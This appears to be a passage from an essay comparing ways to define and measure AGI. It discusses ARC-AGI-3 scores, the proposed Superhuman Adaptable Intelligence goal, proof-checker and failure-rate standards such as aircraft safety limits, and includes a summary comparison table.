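The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises this difference, but its headline overstates it. The adapted setup improves the model's memory without giving it a strategy for the games, and people also remember their reasoning between moves. The standard setup is still better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all in the same way. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed in the standard setup as well, and now publishes both scores.

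Models have also overtaken individual people on ARC-AGI-2. Mowshowitz reports a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the LessWrong post predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's annual competition, where entrants build systems specially for the test, rose from 24.03% last year to 91.25%. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%.

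When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which much of the real world lacks. Because people can learn the games, a low score is evidence that a system falls short of human learning. Once a system scores highly, the test no longer reveals a gap, though one may remain.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

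Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They propose measuring it by how quickly it learns new skills.

The SAI paper objects to Chollet's human benchmark, but its own definition requires a system to "exceed humans", so someone has to decide which humans. SAI is essentially the trainable-person standard with a higher pass mark and some extra tasks.

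The extra tasks have to be useful, though Goldfeder and colleagues admit they have not defined usefulness precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, but say the choice makes little difference to their argument.

The weight given to each kind of task makes a large difference when measuring how quickly a system adapts. Suppose one system learns medical tasks in a day and legal tasks in a month, while another does the reverse. The first adapts faster overall only if medical tasks count for more.

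Speed also needs a unit. If a machine learns a job in an hour from a million examples, and a person learns it in a year from a thousand, the machine is faster measured by time but slower measured by examples. Until someone chooses the tasks, the required skill level and the unit of speed, SAI is more a direction for research than a test that a system could pass.

### Requirements set by the task

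Some tasks have a standard of success that doesn't refer to anyone's performance. A mathematical proof, for example, can be tested by a proof checker, a program that accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra formalised and checked in September, met this standard. It didn't matter how well a typical mathematician would have done, and no human had solved the problem.

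People still have to decide what to prove. According to Live Science's September 2026 article *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, OpenAI's proof shows that a fluid's speed in the equations can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a separate proof in November for a fluid with no outside force, as Terence Tao explained on his blog. A checker can confirm that each proof establishes its statement, but it cannot determine which statement is more interesting or whether someone has translated the original question correctly.

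For other work, the standard can be a maximum failure rate. Some studies of emergency departments, for example, treated a 2% miss rate as acceptable. A machine could show with 95% confidence that its miss rate for a condition is below 2% by correctly diagnosing all of 149 randomly chosen patients who have it. The standard would also need to limit false alarms.

Stricter limits are much harder to test. European guidance for designers of large aircraft says a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this directly would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying. Engineers instead have to calculate the risk from the reliability of individual parts and the ways they could fail together.

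The aircraft limit is also based partly on human performance, although a machine can meet it without being compared with a person. The guidance starts from the record of existing aircraft and their crews, which was about one serious accident per million flight hours. It attributes a tenth of these accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems, then divides that risk among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each may occur at most once per billion flight hours.

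Requirements like these do not measure breadth. A program that could only prove theorems would satisfy a proof checker, and a cancer detector could stay within its failure limit even if it could not read text.

### Comparing the alternatives

The broadest standards are generally the hardest to measure:

| Standard | Breadth | Measurability | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Every environment a computer could simulate | Only rough estimates from samples | The reference machine |
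| Generality relative to chosen tasks | As broad as the list of tasks | Good, if the tasks are easy to sample and mark | The tasks, their frequency, the scoring and the resources |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Short, unfamiliar games | Good | The games, the test setup and the people who set the scale |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | All human tasks and other useful ones | None until someone specifies the tasks and the unit of speed | Which tasks are useful, and which humans to exceed |
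| Proof checker | One kind of task | Exact | The statement to prove |
| Failure limit | Usually one task | Good for common failures, poor for very rare ones | The limit and what counts as a failure |

A definition of AGI could require breadth without using human scores by combining requirements for many tasks, such as the pass mark of 80 for each job in the four-job example. Some real jobs already have suitable checks. For example, an inspector can test whether wiring meets the electrical code.

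Translation is harder, because there is no complete list of what makes a translation good. An employer would probably ask experienced translators to judge the machine's work, and their idea of an acceptable translation would come largely from other translators' work.
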